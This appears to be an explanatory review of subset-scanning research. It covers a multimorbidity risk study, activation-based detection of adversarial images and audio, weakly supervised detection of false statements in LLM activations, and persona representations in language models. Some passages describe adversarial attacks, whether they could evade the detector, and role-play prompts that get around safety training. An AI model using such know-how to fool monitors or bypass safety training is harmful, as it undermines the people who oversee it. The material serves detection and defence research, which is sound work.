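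*Sub-population identification of multimorbidity in sub-Saharan African populations* (Oshingbesan, Kamp and colleagues, 2025) searched for groups at high and low risk of multimorbidity among 1,377 people in Agincourt and 1,777 in Nairobi, all aged 40 to 60. Speakman was last author, and Adebayo Oshingbesan, also at IBM in Nairobi, was first author. The study counted a person as multimorbid if they had at least two of hypertension, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular disease. This applied to 16.4 per cent of participants in Agincourt and 9.7 per cent in Nairobi.

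The score function was

F = C ln(C/B) + (n − C) ln((n − C)/(n − B)),

where *n* is the number of people in a group, C the number with multimorbidity and B the number expected at the site's average rate. In Agincourt, the search found a group of about 226 people aged 53 or over with waists of at least 950 mm. About 78 had multimorbidity, against 37 expected, which gives a score of about 22. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each condition in a group's description, so that a larger penalty produced simpler groups.

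To check that the search was not just finding noise, they made 100 copies of the data, used weighted coin tosses to assign who was ill in each copy, and searched each one in the same way. Every group they reported had a p-value of 0.01, about the lowest possible with 100 copies.

They then applied each group's description to the other site. The table gives four of the ten groups. An odds ratio compares the odds of multimorbidity inside the group with the odds outside it, and 1 means no difference.

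| Group | Found in | Multimorbid there | Odds ratio there | Odds ratio at the other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 53 or over, waist at least 950 mm | Agincourt | 34.5% | 3.57 | 4.19 |
| Women aged 54 or over | Nairobi | 29.5% | 4.91 | 2.13 |
| Thicker artery walls, higher triglycerides (blood fats) and higher waist-to-hip ratio | Nairobi | 33.1% | 5.82 | 3.23 |
| Waist at most 780 mm, waist-to-hip ratio at most 0.92, visceral fat at least 4.33 | Agincourt | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.77 |

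Nine of the ten groups also had clearly higher or lower odds at the other site. The exception was the low-risk group in the last row, whose result in Nairobi was compatible with no difference. The paper describes people in the first group as 3.57 times more likely to have multimorbidity, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their rate of multimorbidity was about 2.7 times that of other people in Agincourt.

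The two high-risk groups from Nairobi in the table had only 28 people in common, so a study that compared only ages and sexes would have missed most of the second one. Oshingbesan and colleagues also point out that groups defined by sex alone had odds ratios of at most 1.6. That comparison favors the method, because eight of the ten groups it found include an age limit and age is already a well-known risk factor. Comparing them with groups defined by age alone would have been a harder test.

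## How did Speakman's group apply subset scanning to neural networks and language models?

In 2018 Speakman, Sridharan, Remy, Weldemariam and McFowland published *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations*, which treats the activations inside a neural network as a dataset to scan. They wanted to detect when a network is processing something unlike its normal inputs, such as an image altered to fool it. The network's output is a poor guide because a classifier can confidently mislabel an altered image, but the activations may still be unusual as a group.

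### Scoring a single input

The analyst first runs a large set of normal inputs through the trained network to build each node's background. Each activation on a new input then receives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of background activations at least as large) / (1 + number of background inputs).

If 69 of 7,000 background images produced an activation at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 70/7,001, or about 0.01. The added 1s keep the p-value above zero when the new activation is larger than every background activation. The search then finds the highest-scoring group of nodes, and the analyst compares its score with the scores of normal inputs that were not in the background set. The method doesn't require retraining the network or having examples of the attack.

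Many nodes output exactly zero for a large share of inputs, so their activations often tie. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how counting every tie as "at least as large" biases p-values upwards. In a later study of language models, the group instead drew the p-value at random from the range that the tie allowed.

To score a group, Speakman and several co-authors used the Berk-Jones statistic, a non-parametric scan statistic from 1979:

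F = N × [ r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)) ],

where N is the number of nodes in the group, α is a threshold and r is the share of the group's p-values below it. Suppose that a layer has 100 nodes and that 12 of them have p-values below 0.05, when chance would give about five. All 100 nodes together score 3.8. The 12 alone score 12 × ln(1/0.05), or 35.9, which is the highest possible score at this threshold, because any other node would dilute the group.

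A normal input also has some small p-values. If it has the expected five, the search selects those five and gives them a score of 15.0, although nothing is wrong. The score of 35.9 is therefore evidence of an anomaly only if normal inputs rarely score that high. If the nodes were independent, about one normal input in 230 would score that high. But nodes in the same layer often rise and fall together, so the analyst has to measure the rate on real normal inputs.

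In practice the researchers let the threshold vary. They sorted the nodes by p-value and scored the lowest one, the lowest two and so on, using the largest p-value in each group as its threshold. The linear-time subset scanning property guarantees that one of these groups has the highest possible score. Varying the threshold can hide a weak signal, though. On a normal input, about 37 of 100 nodes have p-values below 0.37, and together they score about 37, slightly more than the 12 nodes did. The altered input would score about 41 at that threshold if its other 88 nodes behaved normally, which is hard to tell from 37. An upper limit on the threshold helps only if it is fairly low.

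Wang, Neill and Chen studied this problem for connected groups in networks in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022). They assigned random p-values to the nodes of four kinds of network, with no real pattern present, and the highest-scoring group still had an expected score between 132 and 2,677. A real pattern must exceed such scores to count as significant. The search also tends to select loose thresholds and return groups that are too large, because they include many nodes whose p-values are small by chance.

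Their correction replaces α in the formula with the largest share of small p-values expected in any group of the same size when nothing is wrong. They estimated this share from 200 sets of random p-values. In the example of 100 nodes, where any group is allowed, the largest expected share in a group of 12 is 5/12, or 42 per cent. The correction lowers the score of the 12 nodes from 35.9 to 10.5 and the score of the five chance nodes from 15.0 to about 0.9.

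Wang and colleagues did not test the correction on neural networks. Speakman's comparison with normal inputs already guards against false alarms, but it does not remove nodes that were included in the group by chance. Four or five of the 12 nodes would probably have had small p-values even with a normal input, and the search does not show which ones.

### Manipulated images and recordings

Two studies from 2020 measured how well the method detects deliberate attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues scanned an autoencoder trained to rebuild images. They used 7,000 ordinary images as the background and tried to separate 1,500 other ordinary images from 1,500 altered ones. The altered images came from four attack methods, and the researchers kept only those that had fooled a separate classifier.

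Scanning the network's first layers distinguished altered images from ordinary ones with an AUC between 0.86 and 1.0 on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. Deeper layers were much less useful. For one attack on the clothing images, the AUC fell from 0.964 in the first layer to 0.342 in a late one. Cintas and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes the traces of an attack as it compresses the altered image, because it maps the image onto the ordinary patterns it has learned.

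They also compared the scan with Defense-GAN, an existing detector that measures how badly a generative network reproduces an image. With the smallest alterations to the clothing images, Defense-GAN had an AUC of 0.353 and the scan had 0.974. With the largest alterations, Defense-GAN had 0.969 and the scan had 0.999, so the scan's advantage was mainly in detecting subtle attacks.

In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020), Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues used subset scanning to detect recordings that an attacker has altered to make speech-recognition software transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. A listener may not notice the changes. For the DeepSpeech system, they used 800 clean recordings as background and tested 200 clean and 90 altered ones. The best layer gave an AUC of 0.973 on one collection of recordings and 0.982 on another. A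 rival method, which checks whether parts of a recording are transcribed consistently with the whole, had reached 0.936 and 0.930. The scan's best result was only 0.755 on a second system, Lingvo, where the attack was more sophisticated.

In the test where the best layer scored 0.982, the other three scored 0.568, 0.527 and 0.038. The last figure means that altered recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. A defender would have to know beforehand which layer to scan, but the headline figures come from picking the best layer after the tests. Akinwande and colleagues left the choice of layer to future work.

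Neither study tested an attack designed to evade the scan. Akinwande and colleagues argue that such an attack would be slow to produce, because it would have to keep the activations ordinary in every layer, and the existing attack on Lingvo already took about ten hours per recording. Their argument about computing time was reasonable in 2020, but it is weaker evidence than a failed attack would be.

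Both studies scored one input at a time. In *Deep Mining* (2020), Speakman, Cintas and colleagues instead looked for groups of inputs that are "weird together", meaning they have unusually high activations at the same nodes. Detection improved as the share of altered images in a batch rose. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues used this kind of search to find AI-generated images in mixed batches. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best inputs and the best nodes, much as the Fast Generalized Subset Scan alternates between records and attributes.

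### False statements in language models

By 2023 the group was also using subset scanning to audit models for faults that nobody had planted. Speakman appears to have said little in public about AI risk in a personal capacity, so the clearest statements of purpose are those made with colleagues. Speakman was first author of *Detecting Systematic Deviations in Data and Models*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Computer*. It urges researchers on trustworthy AI to get better at finding and describing bias, meaning systematic deviations in data and models.

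In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, with Speakman as last author, pursued that aim in language models. Most detectors of false or toxic text learn from labeled examples, which are expensive to collect and can distress the people who label them. The scan needs only a collection of acceptable text for comparison.

The test used simple statements about cities, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" (true) and "Surrey is a city in Kenya" (false). The researchers ran it on ten random sets, each with 800 sentences, 80 of them false. They scanned two models, Google's BERT and a version of Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion parameters. Both are small and old by current standards.

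Earlier scans had looked for extreme activations in only one direction, but false sentences made some nodes unusually active and others unusually inactive. Rateike and colleagues therefore tried two versions. One runs separate scans for high and low activations and combines the sentences they find. The other looks for extremes in either direction, removes the sentences it finds, and repeats the search until it has three groups. Both use the Higher Criticism statistic, which divides the excess of small p-values by its standard deviation. This statistic tends to favor small groups, which helps when few sentences are false.

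The researchers compared these scans with a classifier trained on labeled sentences about other topics, 1,739 of them false. The table shows the results for OPT. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were false, and recall is the share of false sentences that a method flagged. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 10 per cent.

| OPT layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Sentences flagged |
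|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Trained classifier | 33.0% | 74.2% | 22.5% |
| 20 | Separate high and low scans | 45.0% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 20 | Three either-direction scans | 16.0% | 73.4% | 47.9% |
| 24 | Trained classifier | 27.4% | 75.2% | 27.5% |
| 24 | Separate high and low scans | 69.3% | 41.8% | 7.6% |
| 24 | Three either-direction scans | 14.9% | 68.5% | 47.1% |

At layer 20, the separate scans flagged about 107 of the 800 sentences, of which about 48 were false. The classifier flagged 180, of which about 59 were false. The scans raised fewer false alarms but missed more false sentences, and they used no labeled false sentences. Their precision of 69.3 per cent at layer 24 is less reliable because it varied widely between test sets. The classifier may also have been at a disadvantage because about half of its training sentences were false, compared with only a tenth of the test sentences.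 A stricter cut-off might have suited the test better.

No method had a precision above 12.8 per cent on BERT, so all of them did little better than chance. Rateike and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT has limited capacity to represent falsehood, although they acknowledge that a scan cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

The paper calls the false statements hallucinations, but the models only read them. Recognizing a false sentence is a different task from detecting that a model is about to write one. The unusual activations that the scan found in OPT could reflect an unfamiliar pairing of words as easily as a false claim, since "Surrey" and "Kenya" seldom appear together in ordinary text.

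### Where models represent personas

In the 2025 study of personas, Cintas and colleagues used subset scanning to look for where a model represents a trait or outlook. Rateike and Cintas contributed equally, and according to Rateike, Cintas presented the work at the AIES conference in Madrid that October. The 14 personas were four political positions, five ethical outlooks and five personality traits. For each, the researchers took 300 statements that fitted the persona and 300 that did not, all written by a language model. They fed these to versions of Llama 3, Granite and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each statement.

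They chose a layer without subset scanning, by compressing the activations into a few dimensions and measuring how far apart the fitting and non-fitting statements lay. In all three models, the largest differences were in the last third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centers of the two sets grew from 0.40 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. Much of that increase may reflect larger activations, which are common in later layers. Separation improved much less by the silhouette score, which rose from 0.50 to 0.79. That score does not depend on overall scale and cannot exceed 1.

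The researchers then scanned the last layer of Llama 3 for the activations that best distinguished fitting statements from the rest. The groups found for the five ethical outlooks shared 719 of the layer's 4,096 activations, and each had only 15 to 57 that no other outlook shared. The four political positions shared 386, with 84 to 227 unique to each. Cintas and colleagues conclude that the model represents political views in more distinct places than ethical ones. Comparing four positions with five outlooks makes this result look stronger, since four groups will usually have more unique members than five. The five personality traits are a fairer comparison. They shared only 312 activations, so the number of groups probably doesn't fully explain the large overlap among ethical outlooks.

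The scan was less successful at distinguishing one persona's statements from those of other personas on the same topic. Its precision was between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the 14 personas. A group of nodes that separates conservative statements from non-conservative ones may therefore partly respond to something that political statements have in common.

Finding such a group also doesn't show that its nodes cause the model to behave in a certain way. A scan establishes only that the activations differ, although Rateike and colleagues describe the nodes they found as "responsible for encoding" the patterns. In the persona study, a classifier that used only the selected nodes did as well as one that used the whole layer. This is some evidence that those nodes carry useful information, but the model itself might still make little use of them. To find out, researchers have to change the activations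 and see whether the output changes, which Cintas and colleagues left to future work.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment on a related question in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three larger models answer questions in their default manner and while playing 275 roles, such as a lawyer or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default manner, which gave a direction that measures how much a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, while pushing them towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training.

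Most of that analysis used a middle layer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about the last third, because the two studies measured different things. Cintas and colleagues recorded a model reading ready-made statements and looked for the layer that best separated those that fitted a persona. Lu and colleagues recorded models writing their own answers in character. They calculated the Assistant direction at every layer and chose the middle one for their analysis, but they did not find that the direction existed only there.

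Their most effective intervention worked best in later layers, 46 to 53 of 64 in one model and 56 to 71 of 80 in another. It stopped activations from moving too far from the Assistant end and cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing the models' measured abilities. The final layer, where Llama 3 separated personas best, may be a poor place to intervene because little computation follows it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, skipped a late layer of a smaller model for this reason, after changes there had little effect on the text.

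Danilov and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. They broke activations down into features, which are directions that often match a recognizable concept, and compared the Assistant with four role-play characters. The characters kept many of the Assistant's features but became more distinct from layer to layer. The number of features that introduce a specific subject, such as animals or teaching, rose from two in an early layer to 24 in a middle one and 42 in a later one. A model could therefore have a general Assistant direction by its middle layers and still add most of what distinguishes one persona from another in later layers.
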